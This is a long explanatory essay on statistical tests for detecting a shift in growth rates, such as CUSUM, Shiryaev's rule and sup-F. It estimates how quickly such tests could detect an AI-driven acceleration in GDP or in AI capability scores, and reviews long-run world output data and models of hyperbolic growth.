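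On a log scale, a shift in the growth rate appears as a kink, where the slope changes but the level doesn't jump. The software company Estima notes that the standard Bai–Perron method can't fit a kink, because it also lets the level jump whenever the slope changes. Users can avoid this by applying the method to growth rates, where a kink becomes a change in the average, or by fitting connected lines and searching over the date of the kink.

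### Why a 5% test every year gives far more than 5% false alarms

These tests are designed to be run once, on a complete record. An observer waiting for takeoff will be tempted to rerun them whenever a new figure comes out, and each run is another chance of a false alarm. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reproduces calculations by the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues for the simplest case, where a researcher tests after each new observation whether an average differs from zero, with a 5% false alarm rate for each test.

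| Number of tests | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% |

Ten independent tests would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The figure here is lower because each test reuses most of the data from the one before, but it keeps rising with more tests. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, Stinchcombe and White, 1996) points out that if the tests continue forever, the chance of declaring a break that doesn't exist reaches 100%. The sum of n independent errors is typically about as large as √n, so a standard test divides the sum by √n and compares the result with a fixed limit, such as 1.96. But by the law of the iterated logarithm, the peaks of that ratio grow like √(2 log log n), which rises extremely slowly but eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

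Medical researchers also raise their risk of a false alarm when they repeatedly test a trial's results before it ends. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes McPherson's solution, which is to make each test stricter. Ten tests with a false alarm rate of 1.07% each have a combined rate of 5%. However, researchers have to fix the number of tests in advance, and someone watching for takeoff doesn't know how many they will run.

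### A CUSUM by hand

Sequential rules are designed for data that keep arriving. The simple rule in the first section is a *Shewhart chart*. In 1954, E. S. Page introduced CUSUM, which uses earlier figures as well as the latest.

CUSUM gives each new figure x a score, which is the logarithm of how much more likely that figure would be after the change than before it. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and an average that moves from μ₀ to μ₁,

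score = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ² × [x − (μ₀ + μ₁) / 2].

With averages of 3 and 6 and a standard deviation of 2, this is 0.75 × (x − 4.5). Growth above 4.5% counts as evidence for the change, and growth below 4.5% counts against it. The running total W starts at zero and can't fall below it:

new W = max(0, old W + score).

The alarm goes off when W passes a threshold b. Setting b to the natural logarithm of a number of years guarantees that false alarms are at least that many years apart on average. For 40 years, b is 3.69.

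| Year | Growth | Score | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | −0.68 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9% | −2.70 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.3% | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.4% | −1.58 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.8% | +1.73 | 1.73 |
| 6 | 5.4% | +0.68 | 2.40 |
| 7 | 4.8% | +0.23 | 2.63 |
| 8 | 6.7% | +1.65 | 4.28 |

Higher growth in year 3 raises W slightly, and lower growth in year 4 returns it to zero. W then rises every year from year 5, and the alarm goes off in year 8, the fourth year of faster growth. A Shewhart chart with a line at 7% would still have given no alarm, because growth had not reached 7% in any year.

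The guarantee is very conservative. With a threshold of 3.69, false alarms are close to 200 years apart on average. Lowering the threshold to 2.25 still keeps the average slightly above 40 years, and the alarm then goes off in year 6. The threshold is therefore worth finding by simulation.

Among all rules with the same average time between false alarms, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). This holds if the figures are independent and the user knows how they behave before and after the change.

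Nobody knows in advance how large a takeoff shift would be. If growth moved only to 4%, the average score would be negative and W would keep returning to zero, so this CUSUM would almost never detect the change. A shift to 10% would usually set it off within a year. The sensible choice for μ₁ is therefore the smallest shift that would call for action. Xie and colleagues describe an alternative that tries every size of shift and uses the one that best fits the recent data. This takes more computing, because the user can no longer just update one total, and it needs a higher threshold for the same reason that sup-F does.

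### Shiryaev's rule

CUSUM doesn't require an opinion about when the change will come. The mathematician Albert Shiryaev's rule does, and in return it gives the probability that the change has already happened. Let p be that probability after last year's figure, and ρ the chance that the change arrives in any given year if it hasn't yet. Before looking at the new figure, the observer raises p to

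q = p + (1 − p) × ρ.

If the new figure is L times as likely after the change as before it, then

new p = q × L / (q × L + 1 − q).

L is the exponential of the CUSUM score, so L is 5.6 for the year 5 figure of 6.8%. For an observer who sets ρ to 2%, the probability of a change is 1% after year 4, 16% after year 5, 29% after year 6, 36% after year 7 and 75% after year 8. For an observer who expects takeoff sooner and sets ρ to 10%, the probabilities after the same years are 7%, 52%, 72%, 79% and 96%. If both observers declare a change when the probability reaches 90%, only the second does so by year 8.

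A threshold of 90% keeps the chance that an alarm is false below 10%, but only if ρ is right. This dependence on ρ is a serious weakness when people disagree about whether takeoff is likely at all. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule doesn't require a value for ρ. It updates a number R, which starts at zero, by the formula new R = (1 + old R) × L, and raises an alarm when R passes a threshold.

Halme and Koivunen compared these rules on simulated data in which the average rises by half a standard deviation, with each rule set to give a false alarm every 1,000 observations on average. CUSUM had the shortest delay when the change came at the very start, which was the worst case for every rule. Shiryaev's rule and Shiryaev–Roberts were faster when the change came later, so they may be slightly better for someone who has already been watching a series for many years.

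### Monitoring with a limit on all false alarms

CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Chu and colleagues developed monitoring tests that hold the chance of any false alarm to a chosen level, such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. The observer first fits a model to m past figures from a period when growth was stable. Each new year, the observer takes the gap between actual and predicted growth, adds up all the gaps since monitoring began, and compares the total with a boundary that rises over time. In a version that Horváth and colleagues (2007) describe, the alarm goes off after k new figures if

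|sum of the k gaps| / s > c × √m × (1 + k/m) × (k / (m + k))^γ,

where s is the standard deviation of the gaps in the baseline period. The user chooses γ, which must be at least 0 and less than ½, and it determines how low the boundary starts. The constant c sets the false alarm rate, and is 2.24 for a rate of 5% when γ is 0.

This protection makes detection much slower. With a 40-year baseline and γ at 0, a shift from 3% to 6% adds 1.5 to the left side each year, while the boundary starts at 14.2 and rises by 0.35 a year. If the shift comes as monitoring begins, the alarm goes off in the 13th year. With γ close to ½, it takes about five or six years. A shift that comes 20 years into monitoring takes 19 years to detect with γ at 0, because the boundary has risen in the meantime. These figures leave out noise, which can make the alarm come earlier or later.

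### Growth that itself speeds up

All the rules so far look for a jump from one steady growth rate to another. Economists studying financial bubbles have a test for something closer to hyperbolic growth. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, fit the equation

y(t) − y(t−1) = α + β × y(t−1) + effects of recent changes + noise.

If β is zero, the size of the next change doesn't depend on the current level. If β is positive, a higher level leads to faster increases, which raise the level further, and the series is said to have an *explosive root*. The test statistic is the estimate of β divided by its standard error, and only large positive values count as evidence of an explosive root.

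An earlier version of the test always started at the first observation and extended the end date step by step. Phillips and colleagues also varied the start date, and took the largest statistic from all stretches of data above a minimum length. They applied both versions to US share prices relative to dividends from 1871 to 2010. Their version detected all the well-known episodes, including the crash of 1929, the dot-com bubble and the subprime crisis. The earlier version detected only two and missed the subprime crisis.

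When applied to takeoff, this test should use the logarithm of output. If output is measured in dollars, steady 3% growth has a β of 0.03, so the test would eventually classify any growing economy as explosive. On a log scale, β is zero for steady growth at any rate and about 0.09 for the first ten years of the hyperbolic series in the first section.

Even then, a positive β doesn't prove that growth is hyperbolic. Ten years of growth at 3% followed by ten years at 6% give a β of about 0.05, because growth was faster when output was higher. To distinguish a one-time increase in the growth rate from hyperbolic growth, the observer has to repeat the estimate using only data from after the suspected increase. If growth is steady at its new rate, β should return to about zero.

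The standard critical values are also unsuitable for output, because they are calculated on the assumption that any steady upward trend is small compared with the noise. That assumption is reasonable for share prices relative to dividends, but 50 years of 3% growth add about 1.5 to the logarithm of output, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.14. The observer should instead simulate many series with steady growth and realistic noise, and see how large the test statistic gets by chance.

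### How the rules fail

*Correlated errors* make all of these rules give false alarms too often. A good year for the economy often follows another good year, so four good years provide less evidence than four independent figures would. On a long series, a 5% Chow test gives a false alarm about 15% of the time if 30% of each year's deviation from average growth carries over into the next year, and about 26% of the time if half carries over. A run of errors that are all positive or all negative is a sign of this correlation. Users of Chow or sup-F can correct the noise estimate for it, although Casini and Perron warn that the corrected tests may still give too many false alarms when the correlation is strong. For CUSUM, Xie and colleagues describe a version that scores only the part of each figure that couldn't be predicted from earlier figures.

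The problem is worse for a straight line fitted to log output. If a recession lowers output permanently, every later figure is lower, and the series can drift away from any straight line for decades without a change in its average growth rate. Casini and Perron review tests for a change in slope that work whether shocks are temporary or permanent, and they favour one by Pierre Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu.

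The size of the noise can also change over time. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that sup-F then performs poorly with the usual critical values, and proposed a "wild bootstrap". The user fits a model without a break, multiplies each error by a random number that is as often negative as positive, and rebuilds the series. The rebuilt series keeps its calm and turbulent periods in the same places. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large F becomes when there is no break.

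*A level shift* can look like faster growth. One year of 10% growth, perhaps a rebound from a pandemic, scores 4.1 in the CUSUM above, enough to set off the alarm even if growth then returns to 3%. A level shift also raises average growth after the break, but this effect fades. An extra ten percentage points in the first year raise the average from 3% to 5.5% over four years but only to 3.5% over twenty, whereas after a real shift in growth the average would stay high. A cautious user can cap the score for any single year or fit a model that allows both a jump and a new slope, but both remedies delay detection further.

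*A break near the end of the series* matters most for takeoff, and tests on past data handle it badly. A sup-F search of the middle 70% of 60 annual figures can't place a break in the last nine years. Searching the middle 90% shortens that excluded period to three years but raises the critical value to 9.7. If growth shifts from 3% to 6%, F typically reaches about 4 after two years, 8 after four and 10 after five, so the test would still need about five years. Some tests search right up to the end, but Casini and Perron say they usually perform poorly on samples of ordinary size. An estimated break date at the very edge of the permitted range that moves with each new figure is a warning sign. For recent breaks, Chow's test for a few new observations or a sequential rule is a better choice.

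*A short baseline* leaves the old growth rate uncertain. If annual growth has a standard deviation of two points, an eight-year average has a standard error of 0.7 points, so true average growth could easily be 3.7% when the observer believes it is 3%. The CUSUM with a threshold of 3.69 would then give a false alarm about every 45 years instead of every 200. With a 50-year baseline, an equally unlikely error would be only 0.3 points, and false alarms would come about every 105 years. However, a very long baseline may include an era when growth was different. If extending the baseline by a few years changes the test's result, the old rate is still too uncertain.

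### Which rule suits which series

| Series and purpose | Rule | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Past data, with a date named in advance | Chow | Standard F tables, if the errors are independent |
| Long past record, date unknown | Sup-F, or Bai–Perron for several breaks | Andrews's tables, or a bootstrap if the noise changes |
| GDP growth, watched as figures come out | CUSUM | Simulations with the same correlation as the real data |
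| The same, when observers agree on how likely a change is | Shiryaev | The acceptable chance that an alarm is false |
| A stable series where even one false alarm would be very costly | Monitoring test of Chu and colleagues | The acceptable chance of any false alarm |
| Several decades of log output, possibly hyperbolic | Explosive-root test | Simulations of steady growth with realistic noise |
| A few years of AI capability scores | Connected lines with a search for the kink | Simulations of steady progress |

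For annual or quarterly GDP, CUSUM is the best default. It is easy to update, it doesn't require a forecast of when takeoff will come, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The monitoring test is too slow for most versions of takeoff, since a growth-rate shift could have its main effects well within 13 years.

AI capability scores are harder to work with because the record is short and new models come out at irregular intervals. Such data can support little more than a search for one kink, which is close to Epoch AI's method. To keep watching after that, an observer can fix the old slope and run a CUSUM on how much further above the old line each new model lies than the previous one. Dividing each change by the time since the previous model keeps a long gap between releases from looking like a leap.

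## Calculating how long detection will take

An observer can estimate the detection delay before any data come in, using the size of the change, the amount of noise and the acceptable rate of false alarms. If the estimated delay is longer than the time left to act, the test is of little use. Unless credited to a source, the figures below are original calculations from standard formulas. They cover a jump in average growth, which suits GDP, and a steeper slope in an index of AI capability.

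### A jump in average growth

Suppose that growth has a known average, jumps by δ percentage points on a known date, and has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The simplest plan is to collect n years of new figures and test their average once. That average has a standard error of σ/√n. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5%, the observer draws the alarm line 1.645 standard errors above the old average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the jump, the new average must lie another 0.842 standard errors above the line. The two distances together must equal δ, so

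n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × σ / δ)².

Halving the jump therefore quadruples the wait.

CUSUM doesn't require a known date. Its average yearly score after the change is

I = δ² / 2σ²,

and before the change it is −I. Statisticians call I the Kullback–Leibler information, and it measures how much evidence each year's figure adds. Moustakides (2008), in *Sequential change detection revisited*, gives formulas for the two quantities that matter, with b again as the alarm threshold:

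mean time between false alarms = (e^b − b − 1) / I

average delay = (b + e^−b − 1) / I.

The formulas are exact for Brownian motion, in which the noise arrives continuously, and approximate for annual figures. After the change, the running total W rises by I a year on average, so it would take b/I years to reach the threshold b. The rule that W can't fall below zero shortens this slightly. Before the change, W drifts downwards, and only a run of lucky years can lift it to b. The wait for such a run grows exponentially with b, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to b.

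Let σ be 1.5 points, which is roughly how much world output growth has varied since 1990. For a one-point rise, I is 0.22. One false alarm a century then requires e^b − b − 1 to equal 22.2, which gives a threshold of 3.28, and the average delay is (3.28 + 0.04 − 1) / 0.222 = 10.4 years. The same steps give the other rows:

| Rise in growth | Single test, known date | CUSUM, independent noise | CUSUM, correlated noise |
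|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 56 years | 23 years | 31 years |
| 1 point | 14 years | 10 years | 15 years |
| 2 points | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 6.2 years |
| 3 points | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.5 years |

The single test looks slower than CUSUM for small rises because it must meet a stricter standard. It must detect the rise four times out of five by the stated date, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. CUSUM's figure is an average detection time, and a rule that averages one false alarm a century has about a 20% chance of giving one within 23 years.

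The delay in detecting a one-point rise averages 10 years, with a standard deviation of nearly seven, so a wait of 15 years would not be unusual. The average falls to 6 years if the noise has a σ of 1 point and rises to 15 if σ is 2 points. Allowing only one false alarm in a thousand years would double the 10-year average to 20.

In the first section's example, the alarm had to come within three years, but an alarm line at 7% took 3.2 years on average. CUSUM takes about 2.7 years with the same false alarm rate.

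The table assumes that the observer has tuned CUSUM to the actual size of the shift. Tuning it to a smaller shift delays detection only a little. For example, a CUSUM tuned to a one-point rise would detect a three-point rise in 2.8 years instead of 2.2.

If the noise is independent from quarter to quarter, four quarterly figures contain the same information as one annual figure. Each quarter's growth has a quarter of the annual shift and half the annual noise (measured by standard deviation), so it provides a quarter of the information in a year. Quarterly figures help mainly because the observer doesn't have to wait for the year to end.

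### The effect of correlated noise

The last column of the table assumes that 30% of each year's deviation from average growth carries over into the next year. If the carried-over share is ρ, the variance that matters for a long average is in effect

σ² × (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ).

With ρ at 0.3, the variance is 1.86 times as large, so the effective σ rises from 1.5 points to 2.04. With this σ, the CUSUM formulas give a delay of 15 years for a one-point rise, up from 10. The adjustment is somewhat too large for delays of two or three years, because the correlation's effect has less time to build up.

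An observer who ignored the correlation would have a shorter delay, about 8 years, but would get false alarms every 26 years instead of every 100. To restore the intended rate, the observer must raise the threshold from 3.3 to 5.1, which causes the longer delay.

### The least possible delay

Could a cleverer rule cut the ten years to two or three? In 1971, Gary Lorden set out to find the shortest delay that any rule can achieve. He compared all rules whose false alarms are at least γ years apart on average, and judged each by its worst case: the average delay if the change comes at the least convenient time, after the least helpful run of data. *Beyond boundaries* gives his result. As false alarms become rarer, the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches

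(log γ) / I,

and CUSUM achieves it.

Part of the proof also explains why a threshold of log γ keeps false alarms at least γ years apart, as stated in the previous section. Suppose the observer starts a new test every year. Each test adds up the scores from its starting date, never resets, and raises an alarm if its total passes b. If growth never changes, each test has at most a probability of e^−b of ever raising an alarm. Lorden proved that an observer who acts on the first alarm from any test will wait at least e^b years, on average, for a false one. CUSUM is equivalent to running all of these tests, because W is the highest of their totals, or zero if they are all negative.

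Lorden's formula overestimates the delay, especially when false alarms are fairly frequent. For a one-point rise and one false alarm a century, it gives 21 years, twice CUSUM's actual delay. Even with one false alarm in a million years, it gives 62 years when the actual delay is 51. The formula still shows that making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed number of years, while doubling the shift cuts the delay to about a quarter.

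In 1986, Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay at every false alarm rate, provided that the threshold gives exactly that rate. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) outlines the method, which is to find a lower limit on the delay of any rule and then show that CUSUM reaches it. A different rule therefore can't shorten the ten-year worst-case delay. To shorten it, an observer needs a less noisy series, additional series, or a higher tolerance for false alarms.

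The proof assumes that the figures are independent, but CUSUM can also be optimal when they are correlated. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (Chronopoulou and Fellouris, 2011) proves a similar result for fractional Brownian motion, a kind of noise that can stay correlated over very long periods. The result uses a modified measure of delay and assumes that the observer knows the pattern of correlation.

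Using Lorden's worst case makes little difference here, though some statisticians consider it too pessimistic. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when W is at zero, and the average delay in detecting a one-point rise is then 10.4 years. If the rise comes at a random time, long after monitoring began, W will often be above zero already, and the average delay is about 9 years. Moustakides also defends the worst case because less pessimistic measures assume that the timing of the change has nothing to do with earlier data, which is often false. It could be false for takeoff, since several years of strong growth might encourage the investment in AI that sets it off.

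Knowing when a change is possible can shorten the delay in detecting it. Moustakides gives the example of a building that only an earthquake can damage, and derives a version of CUSUM that returns to zero only when such an event occurs. If a one-point rise in growth could begin only at events that happen once a decade on average, this version would detect it in 7.8 years instead of 10.4. If the events happened once a year, the delay would be 10.0 years. Major AI releases are far too frequent for this to help.

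### A change of slope in a capability index

Suppose an index of AI capability has been rising along a known straight line, and on a known date its slope increases by Δ units per year. Developers release r record-setting models a year, and each model's score has independent noise with standard deviation σ. A model released t years after the change should score Δ × t above the old line, so later models give much stronger evidence than earlier ones.

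The best estimate of Δ gives each model a weight in proportion to t. Its standard error is σ divided by the square root of the sum of the t² values. Over T years, that sum is about r × T³ / 3. For a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, Δ must again be 2.49 standard errors, so

Δ = 2.49 × σ × √(3 / (r × T³)),

and solving for T gives

T = (2.49 × σ × √(3/r) / Δ)^(2/3).

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year, and gave 0.05 as an example of σ when describing their simulated data. If the pace doubles, Δ is 0.55. With six record-setting models a year, T is 0.29 years, or about 3.5 months.

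Only about two models come out in that time, so the result is worth checking with whole models. If they arrive two and four months after the change, the test reaches 80% power only with the second, so the delay is four months. If they arrive after one and three months, the delay is three months.

This is far faster than for GDP because the evidence grows with the cube of time instead of in proportion to it. Noise also delays detection less. Eight times the noise makes the delay four times as long, since 8^(2/3) is 4, and Ho and colleagues' simulations gave 4.1. The same increase in noise would make a single test for a jump in average growth take 64 times as long. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% extends the delay only from 3.5 months to 4.2, which is worthwhile for an observer who repeats the test with every new model.

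More frequent releases make surprisingly little difference. Halving the delay would take eight times as many models.

Epoch AI's scores suggest that these assumptions are reasonable. From September 2024 to June 2026, 13 reasoning models set new records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven a year, and the record rose by 14 points a year. Their scores have a standard deviation of about 1.15 points around a straight line. With these values, the formula gives a delay of about three months in detecting a doubling of the pace. However, the index's 90% interval for the last of these models, Claude Fable 5, runs from 159 to 166, which corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly two points. If every score had independent noise of that size, the delay would be about 4.5 months.

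The most important assumption is that the noise in one model's score doesn't carry over to the next. Luck on a particular set of tests doesn't carry over, but a new training method may raise the scores of all later models too. Such noise accumulates, just as a recession can lower output permanently. If σ is 0.2, noise that disappears with each new model gives a delay of nine months. If each model instead adds a permanent random step of that size, the observer has to test the average gain per model, as with GDP growth, and needs about 29 models, or almost five years. At the original σ of 0.05, the two kinds of noise give nearly the same delay, so the observer doesn't need to know which kind is present.

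### When the old trend is uncertain

Both cases treat the old trend as known, although in practice the observer has to estimate it. For the single test of average growth, the correction is simple. If the test would take n₀ years with a known average, and the observer has m years of old data, then

1/n = 1/n₀ − 1/m.

A one-point rise takes 14 years to detect if the old average is known exactly, and 21 years if it is estimated from a 40-year baseline. For a half-point rise, n₀ is 56 years, which is longer than the baseline, so the right-hand side is negative. The test then can't reach 80% power even with unlimited new data, because 40 years of data don't give a precise enough estimate of the old average.

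Correlation makes detection slower. With ρ at 0.3, n₀ for a one-point rise increases from 14 to 26 years, and the 40-year baseline then increases the delay to 73 years. A three-point rise still takes only about three years to detect.

Errors in the estimated old growth rate affect CUSUM differently, by either delaying detection or making false alarms more frequent. A 40-year average has a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. If the estimate is too high by that much, CUSUM takes about 15 years to detect a one-point rise instead of 10. If it is too low by the same amount, false alarms come every 47 years instead of every 100.

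The same correction applies to the slope of a capability index, with the delay T in place of n and the length of the old record in place of m:

| Noise (σ) | Old trend known | Two-year record | One-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.5 months | 4.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 0.10 | 5.6 months | 7.3 months | 10.5 months |
| 0.20 | 8.9 months | 14 months | 35 months |
| 0.40 | 14 months | 34 months | Never |

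A short record makes acceleration much harder to detect when the noise is high, but matters little otherwise. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found no acceleration on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, but warned that the test had little power to detect a break because the benchmark had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

Detection also takes longer when the date of the change is unknown. As a rough guide, the critical value of 8.7 for a sup-F search over possible dates corresponds to 2.95 standard errors, which would replace the 1.645 in the formulas. This extends the delay for the capability index by a third, to 4.7 months, and more than doubles the single test's delay for a one-point rise in average growth, from 14 years to 32. The CUSUM figures already account for an unknown date.

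### When the change is gradual

A real acceleration might build over years as firms adopt AI. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their test looks for a single breakpoint, and that detecting a more continuous acceleration may require other methods.

Suppose that growth rises steadily over ten years and then stays at its new rate, and that the observer tests the average since the rise began. A total rise of one point then takes 23 years to detect, compared with 14 for a sudden jump of the same size. A rise of three points takes 8.5 years instead of 1.5, and by then growth is 2.6 points higher. Detection time increases by a much larger factor for the three-point rise because a sudden jump of that size would be obvious almost at once, whereas growth changes very little in the early years of a gradual rise.

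The same is true of the capability index. If its pace takes a year to double, the delay increases from 3.5 months to 8.5 months. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme case, since it starts gradually and never settles at a new rate.

CUSUM is poorly suited to detecting gradual acceleration. When tuned to a one-point rise, it counts any growth less than half a point above the old average as evidence against a change. If growth rises steadily by one point over ten years, the average score stays negative for the first five, so W keeps falling back towards zero. Tuning CUSUM to a smaller shift would reduce this problem but would slow its response to a sudden jump.

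### Waiting for the figures

The formulas measure detection time by the period the data cover, so they leave out the delay before the data are published. Our World in Data's *GDP growth (annual %)* (2026), which republishes World Bank figures, still ended at 2024 in its version from late January 2026. The version based on figures from late July ran to 2025. An observer who relies on this series may therefore wait up to seven months after a year ends for that year's growth figure.

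Adding seven months makes little difference if detection takes 23 years, but it increases the delay for a three-point rise from 2.2 years to about 2.8. The delay also depends on when in the year growth changes. Annual growth compares a whole year's output with the previous year's, so if growth rises in July, that year's figure includes only about an eighth of the increase. The next year's figure includes about seven-eighths, but that year doesn't end until 18 months after the change.

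Lags of a few months matter more for a capability index. If evaluators need a month to test each new model, the detection delay grows from 3.5 months to 4.5. If developers also use their models internally for three months before release, outsiders will detect the acceleration after 7.5 months, more than twice the formula's estimate.

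## Trying the test on long-run world output

Economic growth has sped up dramatically at least twice, with the spread of farming and with the Industrial Revolution. A test that couldn't detect those changes would have little hope with a smaller one. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled estimates of world output from one million BC to 2019, in 1990 dollars. They imply these average growth rates:

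| Period | Growth per year | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 0.005% | 15,000 years |
| 5000–1000 BC | 0.06% | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 0.13% | 550 years |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 420 years |
| 1500–1700 | 0.19% | 370 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52% | 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84% | 80 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |

Growth is about 450 times as fast in the last row as in the first, so it clearly accelerated. The timing and shape of the acceleration are harder to establish because many of the early figures are partly assumptions.

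### How the figures are made

World output is population multiplied by income per person, and for most of history nobody recorded either. Researchers estimate ancient populations from scattered censuses and from how many people a given kind of farming could feed. The most widely used early figures come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) quotes their joking admission that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

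Other population series rarely differ from the atlas's by more than 30%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because authors copied and adjusted each other's figures. Even Angus Maddison, who produced the standard estimates of world income, drew heavily on the atlas for all dates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). One climate research database gives the uncertainty in population as ±5% for 1900, ±25% for 1700, ±75% for AD 1 and ±100% for 10,000 BC.

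Incomes are even harder to estimate. Maddison estimated them for AD 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820 and later years. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (1998, reprinted by Equitable Growth in 2014), the economic historian Brad De Long extends the record to one million BC. De Long found that from the early nineteenth century to the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person, and used this to infer incomes before 1820 from population growth. Roodman distrusts the method because before 1820 extra income mostly led to larger populations. Roodman's own series assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year for 10,000 BC and earlier, and fills the gaps between Maddison's early dates by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, world income per person in the series falls slightly after the Black Death,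 although historians think European incomes rose.

Such assumptions can create or hide breaks. De Long describes a method, which he says Maddison preferred, that assumes income per person grew at a constant rate in each region from 1500 to 1820: zero in Asia and Africa, 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and 0.2% in Western Europe. Any acceleration in that period must then come from population, and a test may find a break in 1820 only because the measurements start there. De Long's preferred series also multiplies output per person by an additional factor of four between 1800 and today, to allow for new kinds of goods. Spread over two centuries, this adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth, more than the entire annual growth rate for the eighteenth century in Roodman's series. De Long calls the adjustment somewhat arbitrary and also gives figures without it.

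The joins between sources are another risk. Our World in Data's *GDP growth over the very long run*, which starts in AD 1, combines two editions of Maddison's data with modern figures from international organisations. The early record is also sparse. Roodman's preferred analysis has 35 data points for 12,000 years, which is too few to date a change to within a decade.

### One smooth curve or a few jumps?

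In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. But the hyperbola had fitted the earlier data well, and economists have since tried to explain why.

The best-known explanation comes from Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Suppose that each person has the same chance of inventing something useful. Technology A then grows faster when the population p is larger:

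growth rate of A = g × p,

where g is research productivity per person. Suppose also that better technology leads to more people and leaves average income unchanged. If output is A × p^α on a fixed amount of land, then

growth rate of p = g × p / (1 − α).

The population growth rate is therefore proportional to population, which gives a hyperbola. The data roughly fit this. About 170 million people were alive in AD 1, when population grew 0.06% a year. In 1900 there were 1.6 billion and the growth rate was 0.8%, and in 1960 there were 3 billion and it was 2%.

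Kremer also compared regions that had no contact after rising seas separated them around 10,000 BC. By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. If land area made no difference, the chance of this match would be 1 in 24. The result supports the idea that larger populations invent more, without relying on the ancient growth figures. However, four regions can't show whether world growth accelerated smoothly.

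Kremer then tested whether the relationship between population and its growth had changed over time. A CUSUM test on the whole record found no change. A Chow test also found no break in 1800, but it could find one if the record stopped in 1960. Whether the Industrial Revolution counts as a break therefore depends on including the few decades after 1960, when population growth was slowing.

Roodman's model applies the same idea to output and adds chance:

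growth rate of Y = s × Y^B + d + random shocks.

Here Y is world output, s sets the overall pace, and d covers steady gains or losses, such as depreciation. If B is 0, growth is exponential on average. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to output, as in Kremer's model for population. Any B above 0 gives a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047. Other choices of data give estimates of B from 0.43 to 0.63 and dates from 2041 to 2073.

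Errors in the ancient figures make little difference if they are all in the same direction. When Roodman scaled the figures down or up in line with their uncertainty, B moved only to 0.49 or 0.62, and the date to 2050 or 2043. An error in the figure for a single year could matter more.

Roodman also fitted the model using only the data before each date and checked how surprising the figure for that date was, which is close to what a real observer would have to do. When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to predict them included some of the faster growth. If the model were correct, three results in a row above the 90th percentile would appear somewhere among Roodman's 14 dates only about 1% of the time. An observer using a 5% threshold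 would have had a borderline alarm in 1820 and good evidence of a break by 1913.

Since then the model has done badly in the other direction, and all four figures from 1990 onwards are low. At the 2019 level of output, the fitted equation implies growth of about 7% a year, twice the average of the 2010s. The equation summarizes 12,000 years well but is a poor baseline for detecting a change now, because growth could double and still be no faster than it predicts.

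Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the same history as a series of steady growth rates. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The formula for combining an old mode x with a new mode y is

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

A large value of a makes the change abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. The fitted values are 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. The model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because the model has eight adjustable numbers (three growth rates, three starting sizes and two values of a), while a hyperbola has two or three.

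Hanson's model also fits later data poorly. It puts the midpoint of the change to industry in 2020, when the two modes should be equally large. Growth should then be halfway between their separate rates, or about 5.5% a year. World output grew about 3.5% a year from 2010 to 2019, or about 4.2% with De Long's allowance for new goods, an allowance that Hanson's data include.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that the data can distinguish between these explanations. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single transition fits the data at least as well. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

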